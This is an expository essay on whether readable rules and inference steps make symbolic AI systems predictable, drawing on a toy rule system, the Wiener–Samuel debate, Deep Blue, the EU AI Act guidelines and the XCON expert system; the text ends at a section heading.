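# Do readable rules and inference steps make a symbolic AI system predictable?

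## The claim that readable rules make a system predictable

In symbolic artificial intelligence, programmers write knowledge as explicit rules and facts, and the program draws conclusions from them by stated inference steps. It was the dominant approach to AI from the 1950s into the 1980s. Examples include theorem provers, chess programs, planners and expert systems, which apply rules that specialists supply. Neural networks, the main alternative, store what they have learned in large collections of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about what a network will do by reading its weights one at a time.

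A symbolic system is *inspectable*, meaning that a person can read and understand each rule and each inference step on its own. Many writers on AI have treated this as a reason to trust such systems. However, someone who can read the rules cannot necessarily foresee the system's behavior, and a system with only three rules is enough to show this.

### A system with three rules

The system stores a single fact, the positive whole number (1, 2, 3 and so on) that currently stands on a counter. Its rules are these:

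1. Stop: if the number ends in 7, print it and halt.
2. Double: if the number is below 20, double it.
3. Subtract: if the number is 10 or more, take 3 away.

Each use of a rule is one inference step. When the counter is at 5, only the doubling rule applies. When it is at 10, both doubling and subtracting apply, and the rules don't determine which to use next. A separate part of the program, its *control strategy*, makes that choice. Suppose the program goes down the list in order and uses the first rule that applies. Starting from 5, the counter then runs 5, 10, 20, 17, and the program prints 17. If the programmer swaps the last two rules, so that subtracting comes before doubling, the counter runs 5, 10, 7, and the program prints 7.

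Starting from 3, the two orders differ more. Double-first gives 3, 6, 12, 24, 21, 18, 36, 33, 30, 27, and the program prints 27. Subtract-first gives 3, 6, 12, 9, 18, 15, 12, and the counter then repeats 9, 18, 15, 12 forever.

A programmer can also leave the order of the rules unspecified and have the program *search*, trying many sequences of rules and keeping the best, or the first that succeeds. From 4 there are four possible sequences, three ending in 17 and one in 7. A search for the smallest printable number therefore gives 7, while a search that stops at its first success may give either, depending on which branch it tries first.

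People who call a system transparent often confuse four different things. The easiest of these is reading a rule. Anyone can read and understand all three rules in under a minute, and the rules have no hidden meaning.

Explaining a past output is nearly as easy. The program printed 17 when it started from 5 because it doubled twice, subtracted once, and reached a number that ends in 7. This explanation is complete and correct, but it doesn't show that the subtracting rule also applied at 10, because it lists only the steps the program took. Someone who has seen only this explanation could not tell what the program prints starting from 4, or whether it ever stops starting from 3.

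*Action prediction* means saying in advance which output the system will give on a particular input. To do this, the reader needs the control strategy as well as the rules, and then has to work through the run by hand. With the double-first order, every starting number below 20 except 7 leads to 27 if it is divisible by 3 and to 17 if it is not. This pattern provides a shortcut, but no rule contains it, so someone has to discover it, and it fails if the programmer swaps two lines.

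*Property prediction* means saying in advance that every output will have, or lack, a stated feature. Some properties of the toy system are obvious, such as that every printed number ends in 7. A less obvious one is that if the starting number is not divisible by 3, the program will never print a number that is, since neither doubling a number nor subtracting 3 from it can turn a non-multiple of 3 into a multiple. This holds for both orders and for search, so a person can be certain of it without knowing the control strategy or being able to predict a single output. But predicting a property is not always easier than predicting an output. For example, every run halts under the double-first order, while some runs under the subtract-first order never halt, and reading the rules one by one would not reveal either fact.

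The argument about divisibility is a small *static analysis*, which derives facts about a program's behavior from its text without running it. An analysis is *sound* if it never yields the verdict that a property holds when it does not. A sound analysis can still fail to establish a property that does hold. For example, from 5 the counter can reach only 10, 20, 17 and 7, so the program will never print 47. An analysis that tracks only divisibility by 3 cannot establish this, because neither 5 nor 47 is a multiple of 3. By contrast, suppose a tester runs the subtract-first version from 1, 2, 4 and 5, sees it halt each time, and concludes that it always halts. This method is unsound, because the program does not halt from 3. Sound analyses of real programs also leave questions open, and Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general method can be sound and settle every such question.

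### The optimistic view

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, gathered statements of the optimistic view in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He presented the view as common but did not call it a consensus. The view is roughly that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, that a design people can inspect allows further checks, and that logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones.

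The earliest AI researcher in the collection is Margaret Boden, who in 1977 compared the field to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knows enough magic to set the brooms carrying water but not enough to stop them. Boden asked how to write programs that would tend to keep control in human hands. Part of her answer was that programs should be "intelligible and explicit", with nothing important buried in procedures of obscure purpose. This is sound advice for programmers, but it is less clear that it would have helped the apprentice, because his instruction to the broom was already intelligible.

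Julia Galliers argued in 1988 that a theory written as logical axioms is open to examination, and that two readers cannot interpret the same axiom differently because logical languages have a precise semantics. She argued that this helps people find parts of the theory that contradict each other or don't behave as everyone expected when the theory was in English. Galliers contrasted this with ordinary computer code, in which the properties of interacting agents are often implicit in the system as a whole, so nobody can isolate the effect of one part.

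Galliers's argument is about checking a theory, which is close to property prediction, and it is strong there. Logical axioms have an advantage over the toy rules, because what follows from them does not depend on the order in which anyone derives it. But a program that reasons from axioms still has to take them in some order, and that order determines which conclusion it reaches first and whether it reaches a given one in the time available. The complaint about ordinary code therefore also applies to rules. The endless loop from 3 is implicit in the subtract-first system as a whole, and no single rule is responsible for it.

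In 1996, Blay Whitby wrote that the safety problems of search-based problem solvers and knowledge-based systems are "as nothing" beside those of neural networks and genetic algorithms, where engineers can confirm that a program works on a number of cases but typically never learn exactly how. Whitby may well have been right about this. But knowing how a program works mainly helps people explain it, as does the greater transparency that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, find in decision trees. One system can be far easier to explain than another even when people are poor at predicting both.

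The best evidence for the optimists comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a formal specification. MIRI's post lists flight controls, rail controls, pacemakers, compilers and operating system kernels among the systems engineers had verified in whole or in part by 2013. Proofs can expose rare faults that testing tends to miss. Verification is the strictest form of property prediction, and it requires an explicit text to reason about. Muehlhauser acknowledged its limits. John Fox, who worked on the safety of medical AI, had warned in 1993 that such a guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards the system will face in use. Jonathan Bowen and Michael Hinchey added in 1995 that even in CICS, a project often cited as a major success of formal methods, the developers had applied them to only about a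 tenth of the system.

*A white box solution to the black box problem of AI* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2024) presents a much bolder version of the view. It calls symbolic AI a completely transparent white box, meaning its whole mechanism is open to view, and holds that people can verify the safety of its decisions by logic. Kalmykov and Kalmykov propose to build it from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same if-then rules, which determine each cell's next state from its own present state and those of its neighbors. They would derive the rules from a general theory of the subject, and they cite their own tests of several ecological hypotheses as a precedent.

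Kalmykov and Kalmykov define understanding as the ability to reproduce a decision process logically "in our imagination, in text, or in a computer". By that definition, a person can understand the toy system just by running it on a computer, so understanding it in this sense doesn't guarantee that anyone knows the outcome beforehand. They also count chess as a white-box model because it is discrete and deterministic, but nobody can predict the result of a game from the rules alone.

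They list combinatorial explosion among four barriers that have held symbolic AI back, since a search through every logically possible option can take longer than the universe will last. They propose to avoid search by letting the local rules assemble the overall result, in a time proportional to the size of the model. This makes the simulation practical to run but does not remove the need to run it. For many cellular automata, no one knows a quicker way to find the pattern after a thousand steps than to compute all thousand steps.

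Muehlhauser questioned whether logical systems stay more transparent as they grow. A logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes (a Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by probabilities), but Muehlhauser was less sure about 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. One can at least query the network for the probability it assigns to a statement, Muehlhauser observed, and one cannot necessarily do the same with the rules. The point about rules is disputable, since a person can ask a rule system whether a statement follows from what it contains, and many such systems exist to answer that question. But the answer may require a long search, so querying the system can take the time that reading the rules was supposed to save. MIRI's post left open the question of scale, and also how much of a system's transparency depends on the system and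 how much on the quality of the interface through which people inspect it.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The objection to the claim that readable rules make a system predictable predates the best-known statements of that claim. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's proposed Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. One version of the remark is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He attributed the belief that they cannot to a fallacy, the assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. He allowed that this assumption is often useful, but said people too easily forget that it is false.

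In the toy system, for example, a reader can understand all three rules without knowing that the subtract-first version loops from 3. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), adapted in part from the introduction to Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, makes the same point about large programs. A programmer can write general prescriptions for how a program should adapt, but this does not mean the programmer can grasp their remote consequences after millions of operations, during which the program has also been interacting with its task. The article quotes a researcher who said it seemed "indubitably true" that computers do only what people program them to do, but added that none of the usual conclusions follow from this.

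In 1960 the matter became a public dispute in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the popular belief that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it. He thought the belief was dangerous because people inferred from it that a machine must always remain under its makers' control.

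Wiener's main argument was that people may understand a machine's behavior too late, even if they can eventually understand any machine they build. Machines operate far faster than people do, so a machine may finish long before anyone understands what it did, and by then criticism can no longer prevent anything. Wiener, too, cited the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned if he had needed to look up the charm that stops the broom.

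Wiener's example was checkers. In his description, the simplest game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and lost and the mobility of the pieces, then picks the move with the highest total. Opponents find its play rigid. A learning machine periodically reviews the record of past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. The list of factors stayed fixed and readable, but people who had played these machines reported unforeseen tactics and originality in the weighting.

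Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of these checkers programs, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes that last clause more fully, including the words that direct it at Wiener by name. Samuel argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

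The two contradicted each other almost word for word, but they agreed about what had happened in the checkers games. Burck (1964) set out Samuel's account of the program in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*. A game of checkers involves about 10<sup>40</sup> possible choices, far too many for the machine to run through, so Samuel gave it one routine for remembering past positions and how they had turned out, and another for improving its appraisal of positions. The program soon beat him consistently. Samuel insisted that it did so without using any information or technique unknown to people. He said its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds a detailed and unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

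That concession settles the question of prediction. If checking the machine's analysis takes a person years, he cannot say what move the machine will make before it makes it, however well he knows the instructions, which was Wiener's point about time. Samuel was right that every move follows from what the programmer supplied, just as every number the toy system prints follows from its rules. But a result can follow from the rules without being foreseeable by someone who has read them, and the phrase about what comes out and what goes in blurs this distinction. Many years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified because computers had done so much for human progress. That judgment concerns the harm computers had done up to then and does not address the argument about foresight.

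### Understanding the parts and simulating the whole

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton later separated several things that people mean by a transparent model. He was writing about models trained on data, but two of his terms fit this dispute well. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which is close to what "inspectable" means for a symbolic system. It is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output, as action prediction by hand requires.

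Rules guarantee at most the first. Lipton argues that rule-based systems, like linear models and decision trees, are not intrinsically interpretable, because human patience and memory are limited. A long enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Lipton also notes that simulatability depends on both the size of the model and the amount of computation behind one output, and that one can be large while the other is small. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions can have more than a million end points, too many for anyone to survey. Yet a person can predict its answer for one input by following a single path and answering 20 questions. Action prediction is therefore easy, but a claim about every possible output requires a systematic check of the whole tree. The rules of a search program, by contrast, may fit on a page, while the work behind a single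 move may exceed what a person could do in a lifetime. Muehlhauser's comparison of 200 rules with 100,000 covers the difficulty that comes from size but not the difficulty that comes from computation, which can arise with three rules or thirty.

Samuel's checkers program had readable factors, but its own author could not always predict its moves. This case refutes the simplest form of the claim, that readable parts always make a system's next output foreseeable. It does not show how common such systems are, or what their readers can still establish about them. For any symbolic system whose rules, facts and control strategy can be inspected, we need to find out whether a person who has read them can predict the system's output on a new input with less work than running it, and whether anyone can show that the system will never produce some stated kind of output.

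## Deep Blue: explicit chess rules and search

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. It lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Like Samuel's checkers program, it combined rules that people could read with a search that nobody could follow by hand. Its search was far larger than Samuel's, and its programmers later described in some detail what they had failed to foresee.

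### How a chess program chooses a move

A program of this kind contains the rules of chess, which determine the legal moves in any position. It also contains an *evaluation function*, a formula that programmers write by hand to score each position. A very simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. It adds 0.5 for a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns on it) and 1 if the enemy king lacks cover, then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

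Suppose the two sides are level and the program is choosing between two moves. Move A puts a rook on an open file. Move B uses a rook to capture a knight. The opponent has two replies to each:

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: rook to open file | A1: quiet move | +0.5 |
| A: rook to open file | A2: strips cover from own king | +1.5 |
| B: rook takes knight | B1: takes the rook | −2 |
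| B: rook takes knight | B2: quiet move | +3 |

*Minimax* is the rule that each side picks what is best for itself, so the program gives each of its moves the score of the opponent's lowest-scoring reply. A scores +0.5 and B scores −2, so the program plays A. If it had searched only its own move, it would have scored A at +0.5 and B at +3, and played B. The choice changes with the depth of the search, even though the rules and the formula stay the same.

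*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same result with less work. After calculating that A is worth +0.5, the program scores reply B1 at −2. B is then worth at most −2, whatever B2 scores, so it cannot beat A and the program skips B2. If the program had scored B2 first, it would have needed to score both replies. The search order changes the amount of work but not the value of the best move, whereas changing the order of the rules in the counter program changed its output.

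The number of possible lines of play grows very quickly with search depth. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so six half-moves (three by each side) give about 1.8 billion lines, and eight give about 2.3 trillion. If alpha-beta always examined the best moves first, it could complete the eight half-move search by scoring only about 3 million final positions. No program orders moves that well, but good programs come close enough to search several half-moves deeper than they could without alpha-beta.

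Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's custom chips, reported in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the machine used 480 of them and could examine up to 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it typically searched every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves and followed some forcing lines much further. Its evaluation function had more than 8,000 features. Even if the search always tries the best move first, going 12 half-moves deep requires scoring about 3.7 billion positions. That would take Deep Blue about 18 seconds, while a person scoring one position a second without sleeping would need about 117 years.

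### Attempts to predict its moves

Kasparov had a lot of practice predicting computers. His aide Mig Greengard told the radio producer Stephanie Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that Kasparov used to set traps that computers always fell for. He set one in game two of the rematch, but Deep Blue avoided it and played a very strong move instead.

In the computer chess forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Robert Hyatt discussed move 37, the main source of Kasparov's suspicions. Kasparov believed that moving the queen to b6 would win a pawn and that any computer would play it. Deep Blue moved a bishop to e4 instead. The machine's log, which Hyatt reproduced, shows that 33 seconds into the search Deep Blue still ranked the queen move highest, with a score of 55 (about half a pawn). One level deeper, the queen move's score fell to 32, and the bishop move replaced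 it with a score of 37. Kasparov had correctly predicted the move that the rules and evaluation function would select at one depth, but Deep Blue had time to search one level deeper.

The log explains a past output reasonably well, since it shows when the program's preference changed and by how much. But for each level it prints only the predicted line of play, out of the billions searched, and it would not have helped anyone foresee the move.

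Deep Blue's own programmers did little better at predicting its moves. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, Campbell, who was responsible for the evaluation function, recalled many cases in which a move upset the team, who assumed it was a bug. After a deep investigation, they would find that every other move lost or made the position significantly worse. Campbell explained that human players have "censors" that rule out most moves as senseless before any analysis begins. These censors are almost always right, but they occasionally rule out a good move, which a program that examines every move can find.

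Errors in the code were just as hard to recognize. Campbell said that programmers could find horrendous mistakes in a chess program that had been playing reasonable chess all along because its search made up for them. A program's moves, whether strange or sensible, were therefore weak evidence of whether its code was correct.

Knowing Deep Blue's evaluation function was also not enough to foresee its effects on play. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, Hsu noted that even beginners' books advise putting a rook on an open file. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked with the team, found by playing against Deep Blue day after day that whenever it could open a file for a rook by exchanging pawns, it did so too early. He described the problem to the New York Times in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). The original rule, which gave a bonus for a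 rook on an open file, was readable and correct as chess advice. Combined with a search for the highest score, it led the program to open the file at the first opportunity to get the bonus. The fix was to award points for a well-placed rook even before the file opened.

The same article contains the best evidence that people could predict Deep Blue's moves after all. Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, said that Fritz, a commercial program running with about a thousandth of Deep Blue's power, had reproduced 80 percent of its moves in the match within a minute or so. Fritz took six to eight hours to find most of the others and never found about 1 percent. Friedel made this estimate afterward, and many moves in any chess game are obvious, but it suggests that someone could have predicted most of Deep Blue's moves with much less computation than Deep Blue used. They would have needed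 to run another search, though, rather than read Deep Blue's rules, and they could not have known beforehand which fifth of the predictions would be wrong. If each prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting ten moves in a row is only about 11 percent.

### The bug in game one

Campbell attributed one of Deep Blue's unpredictable moves to a bug. Near the end of game one, which Kasparov was winning, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on its 44th move. The game record in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows that Kasparov advanced a pawn in reply and the game ended there. Campbell told Foo that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to a completely different one.

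Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue* gives the same account, according to passages that another participant quoted in Hyatt's thread. Hsu writes that the intended move was rook to f5, and that the same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. The bug was in how the program handled its time limit, and Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, fixed it that night. Two members of the team have now confirmed the bug, and both called its result a random move, though nobody had programmed a random choice.

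According to a more popular story, the move frightened Kasparov into overestimating the machine, so he resigned game two in a position he might have drawn. Campbell offered this to Foo as a theory. Greengard asked Kasparov about it and reported that Kasparov called it ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him.

The fault was in the control strategy, which also handled the time limit. Someone who checked all 8,000 features of the evaluation function and every rule of chess would not have found it.

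### Predicting the result instead of the move

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use Deep Blue to argue that some prediction is possible even when a system's particular moves can't be predicted. They present this as a general lesson for AI safety. They first consider a machine that could do only exactly what people told it. Its programmers would have had to enter a move for every possible position, and there are far too many positions for this. Even if the programmers had managed it, the machine would have played only the moves they thought good, and they were not strong enough to beat Kasparov.

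To make Deep Blue a better player than themselves, the programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its specific moves. They could still be justifiably confident that its moves would tend to lead to positions that the rules of chess define as won, even without knowing how it would respond to a particular attack on its king.

The distinction is sound, but the confidence is open to question, because an earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov fifteen months before and the final margin in 1997 was only one point. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) says more carefully that nobody could determine by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, though an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Reading the program can show its goal, but evidence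 of how often it succeeds has to come from elsewhere. Campbell said the team got theirs by watching it play grandmasters and other programs, and by regularly rerunning a large set of test positions.

It is slightly inaccurate to say that Deep Blue aims to win, because in most positions checkmate lies far beyond its search. It looks instead for a high score, which its designers hope will go with winning. In the case of the rook and the pawn exchange, the high score did not go with winning.

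This gap is manageable in chess, for reasons that do not apply to most other goals. The rules define a win exactly, so anyone can tell whether the program won. Everything that matters happens on the board, and the program can work out the effect of a move there without error. A failure means only a lost game, so the team could let the machine fail hundreds of times and correct the formula each time.

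Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of a harder goal is to act so that the consequences are not harmful to humans. Nobody has defined harm as exactly as checkmate. A program would also have to predict effects in a world whose rules it knows only partly, and people might not notice a failure in time or be able to undo it. Searching harder doesn't close the gap between the score and the goal, and it can widen it by finding more ways to collect points, including ways its programmers never had in mind. In chess, a deep enough search eventually reaches a real win or loss, which corrects a misleading score. A search for harmless actions can't be corrected this way unless someone has already defined harm.

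Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept much of this. They compare the designer of such a system to an engineer who has no idea how an airplane will fly but assures everyone that it is very safe, and they argue that it is hard to see what other guarantee is possible for a general intelligence facing unforeseen problems. They want the assurance to rest on verifying what the system is trying to do. But that requires a statement of the goal to check the system against, and we lack one for harm. They also don't discuss a more modest guarantee about the actions themselves, which was possible for Deep Blue.

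### What people could predict exactly

Deep Blue would play only legal moves, and a person can confirm this by checking only the part of the program that lists the legal moves and the part that picks one from the list. The moves would be legal even if the evaluation function was mistaken and the search was too large to follow. Even the move the bug produced in game one was legal. This guarantee depends on those two parts being correct and on the hardware working. A few months before the rematch, a faulty chip caused Deep Blue's search to include a queen that was not on the board, and the team needed two weeks to deal with the problem.

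In some endgames people could predict much more. Campbell said that Deep Blue had tables giving the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces, and of some with six. A program builds such a table by working backward from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the checkmated player. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this marking until no more positions can be marked as won or lost, and the remaining positions are draws.

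Anyone can use the table to check that a program following it will win from a given position against any defense, even if the win takes hundreds of moves. If the program also has a fixed rule for choosing between equally good moves, anyone can look up its next move too. This is possible because the table stores the results of a complete search done in advance, but it contains no shorter reason for those results.

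Deep Blue lacked some of the shortcuts that people use. Grandmasters know that a rook and two pawns against a rook and one pawn, with all the pawns on the same side of the board, is normally a draw. That position has seven pieces, counting the kings, which was too many for Deep Blue's endgame tables. Campbell said the machine would have scored the position in its own favor and played on for hours, so the team arranged for a person to decide on draw offers.

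The enormous number of lines in chess does not rule out a similar shortcut for the whole game. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel pointed out that nim, in which players take objects from heaps, has more possible moves than chess even at a moderate size, yet a little arithmetic on the heaps gives a winning move whenever there is one. He suggested that chess might have an easy strategy too, though nobody has found one.

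However, Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no fast general method exists for chess on an *n*-by-*n* board with no limit on the length of a game. Any algorithm that correctly decides, for every position, whether White can force a win must in the worst case take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Unlike many results about how hard problems are to compute, the proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption.

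The theorem shows that a game can have short, completely readable rules and still have consequences that no method can always work out quickly, but it has limited relevance to Deep Blue. An ordinary board has 64 squares, so a large enough table could in principle answer every question about it. The proof also does not cover versions of the game with a drawing rule like the one in real chess, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Finally, the theorem concerns who wins under perfect play, whereas predicting Deep Blue means working out what one imperfect program will do in three minutes.

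### Yampolskiy's stronger conclusion

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a much more pessimistic lesson from the same example. Deep Blue's developers, he wrote, did not know what it would decide at each turn and could predict only that it would try to win. He argued that people must be in the same position with any superintelligence, which he defined as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict all its decisions, he reasoned, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concluded that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

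The proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it unaided, but a person with a copy of Deep Blue's program and several centuries could work out its next move by hand without being good at chess. The argument is more plausible if it covers only predictions that people make in time and from their own understanding. Even then, it shows only that people must predict some decisions incorrectly. A weak player can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, including any that are the only legal move, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance.

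Yampolskiy's conclusion about safety does not follow from this. It would follow only if nobody could guarantee anything about a system's actions without predicting each one, but Deep Blue's programmers could guarantee that its moves would be legal without predicting them. "Safe" is far harder to define than "legal", but that difficulty would remain even if the system were less intelligent than its makers. Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a separate argument that does not depend on how intelligent the system or its makers are.

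### Minimax in the EU's definition of AI

The European Union's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. Among other things, the system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. The Commission issued guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and a final text that July. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence System Definition* (2025), a legal commentary on the February version, lists chess programs based solely on minimax among the excluded systems.

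The final wording, in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is less definite. It gives a chess program that uses minimax with a heuristic evaluation function as an example of a class of systems that "may" fall outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission adds that no list can automatically determine which systems the definition covers. A minimax chess program is therefore probably, but not certainly, outside it.

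The Commission excludes such systems because they have a limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their output autonomously, and it notes that the chess program assesses positions without learning from data. Yet in the same document it treats learning after deployment as optional for an AI system and counts expert systems and search methods as AI techniques. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticized the examples inside and outside the definition for lacking an obvious underlying logic, and the chess program is a good illustration.

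The exclusion is based on the assumption that a program with fixed, hand-written rules is simpler than one that learns. That is right in one respect, since its rules do not change. The Commission does not claim that such a program is predictable, and there is little need to regulate chess. But a regulator would be wrong about Deep Blue if they assumed that, because it did not learn, its makers could foresee what it would do.

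Leading chess engines have since moved away from hand-written evaluation. Stockfish, one of the strongest, added a neural network to its evaluation in 2020 and removed the last of the hand-written formula in a version released in 2024, because the network judged positions better. It kept the explicit rules of chess and a search descended from alpha-beta. Its programmers are as sure as before that it will play legal moves, and they still can't predict its particular choices, just as they couldn't under the old formula. But they can no longer make the kind of repair that Deep Blue's team made after Benjamin's discovery, when it traced a bad habit to the points for a rook on an open file and changed them.

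## XCON and Starburst: rules that set off other rules

Deep Blue's moves were hard to foresee because it searched so many positions. XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using in January 1980 to configure its computers, hardly searched, yet its output often surprised the experts who supplied its knowledge. It had hundreds of rules, later thousands, and any rule that fired could change the facts that other rules tested.

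DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Many orders lacked a necessary part or included parts that would not work together. DEC had tried and failed several times to configure orders automatically with conventional programs. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on a rule-based program, known as both R1 and XCON. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a version with 772 rules. It took an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, typically about 90 components, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams showing technicians where to put each part.

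### The recognize-act cycle

XCON is a *production system*, a program whose if-then rules all read and change one shared store of facts, the *working memory*. McDermott first wrote it in the language OPS4 and moved it in 1980 to OPS5, which differs mainly in making the conditions of a rule easier to write and read. An OPS5 program does not run its rules in the order in which they appear in the text. It repeats three steps, which together form the *recognize-act cycle*:

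1. Match: find every rule whose conditions fit the facts now in working memory.
2. Conflict resolution: choose one of these rules.
3. Act: carry out the chosen rule's action, which adds, changes or deletes facts.

The program stops when no rule matches or when a rule halts it. One rule sets off another by adding a fact that completes the other's conditions, rather than by calling it by name. A rule can also block another by deleting a fact that the other needs.

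A production system's control strategy, called conflict resolution, chooses which matching rule to fire next. OPS5 programmers can only choose between the two strategies built into the language. The simpler one, LEX, never fires a rule twice on the same facts. It selects the rule that matches the newest facts, breaks ties by selecting the rule with more conditions, and chooses arbitrarily if rules are still tied. XCON relied heavily on the principle that a rule should fire before another if it matches all the same facts and at least one more. This assumes that the rule with more matching facts is specialized for the situation. Apart from this, McDermott wrote, it often made no difference which rule fired.

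A simplified version of some of McDermott's own rules shows how much this principle can change. Suppose working memory contains five facts. The current subtask is assigning power supplies, a unibus adaptor (a module that connects peripheral devices) is in the cabinet, there is space for its power supply, a power supply is available, and a regulator is available. The program has two rules:

- General: if the subtask is assigning power supplies, a module of any type is in the cabinet, there is space for its supply and a supply is available, put the supply in the space.
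- Exit: if the subtask is assigning power supplies, end the subtask.

Both rules match on the first cycle. General matches four facts and Exit matches only one of those four, so General fires. On the second cycle no supply is left, so only Exit matches, and it ends the subtask. The finished cabinet has a power supply but no regulator.

An expert now points out that a unibus adaptor needs a regulator as well. The programmer leaves both rules alone and adds a third:

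- Special: if all of General's conditions hold, the module is a unibus adaptor and a regulator is available, put the supply and the regulator in the space.

All three rules match on the first cycle. Special fires first because it matches the same four facts as General, plus the regulator. General then no longer matches, and Exit ends the subtask with the regulator in the cabinet.

General's text is unchanged and still covers a module "of any type", but the rule no longer fires for a unibus adaptor when a regulator is available. A person couldn't discover this by reading General alone, because it results from Special and the conflict resolution strategy.

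If the order contains no regulator, General fires as before and the cabinet is wrong again. McDermott had another rule that adds a regulator to the order in this case. Special's conditions are then all met, so Special fires on the next cycle, even though the rule that added the regulator does not mention Special.

### How far people could foresee XCON's output

McDermott limited these interactions by dividing the work into subtasks, or *contexts*. Each configuration rule had conditions that let it fire only in a particular context. The 84 contexts had about eight rules each, and the one for assigning power supplies had nine. A programmer checking what a new power supply rule might disturb could therefore start with those nine rules instead of all 772.

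Predicting a whole configuration was much harder. XCON fired an average of 1,056 rules per order across 20 sample orders. McDermott estimated that about three different rules could come directly after any given rule, but called it "more or less impossible" to determine the average precisely, since someone would have to trace the effects of every possible order. Watching the program run was also an incomplete guide, because about a third of the rules, excluding those that only produced the printed output, did not fire on any of the 20 orders.

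Missing rules caused many of the early surprises. McDermott had pressed the experts for every relevant condition, and they had typically assured him that nothing was missing. When they saw the first version's output, they asked how it could have done that. The conditions they then supplied usually seemed obvious. The experts could recognize a wrong configuration without being able to list in advance all the conditions that would prevent one.

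Explaining a mistake was easy by comparison. The context of the mistake was usually obvious, and this led McDermott to the rule responsible. He would ask the expert what should have happened, then copy the rule and add a condition to the copy, much as in the regulator example. He reported that harmful side effects were rare and usually stayed within one context.

In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's configurations for 50 orders. They found 12 errors in its knowledge, which McDermott corrected, and judged the system good enough to replace people. DEC staff expected it to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long. But 50 orders were too small a sample of the possible ones. In his 1981 paper *The Formative Years*, McDermott reported that users filed problem reports on about 40 percent of the orders processed between May and December 1980. The causes fell fairly evenly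 into five groups: incorrect rules, missing rules, incorrect component descriptions, input mistakes, and complaints about configurations that were correct. If each of the reported orders had one problem, incorrect or missing rules affected about 16 percent of all orders processed in that period.

### Why XCON became hard to change

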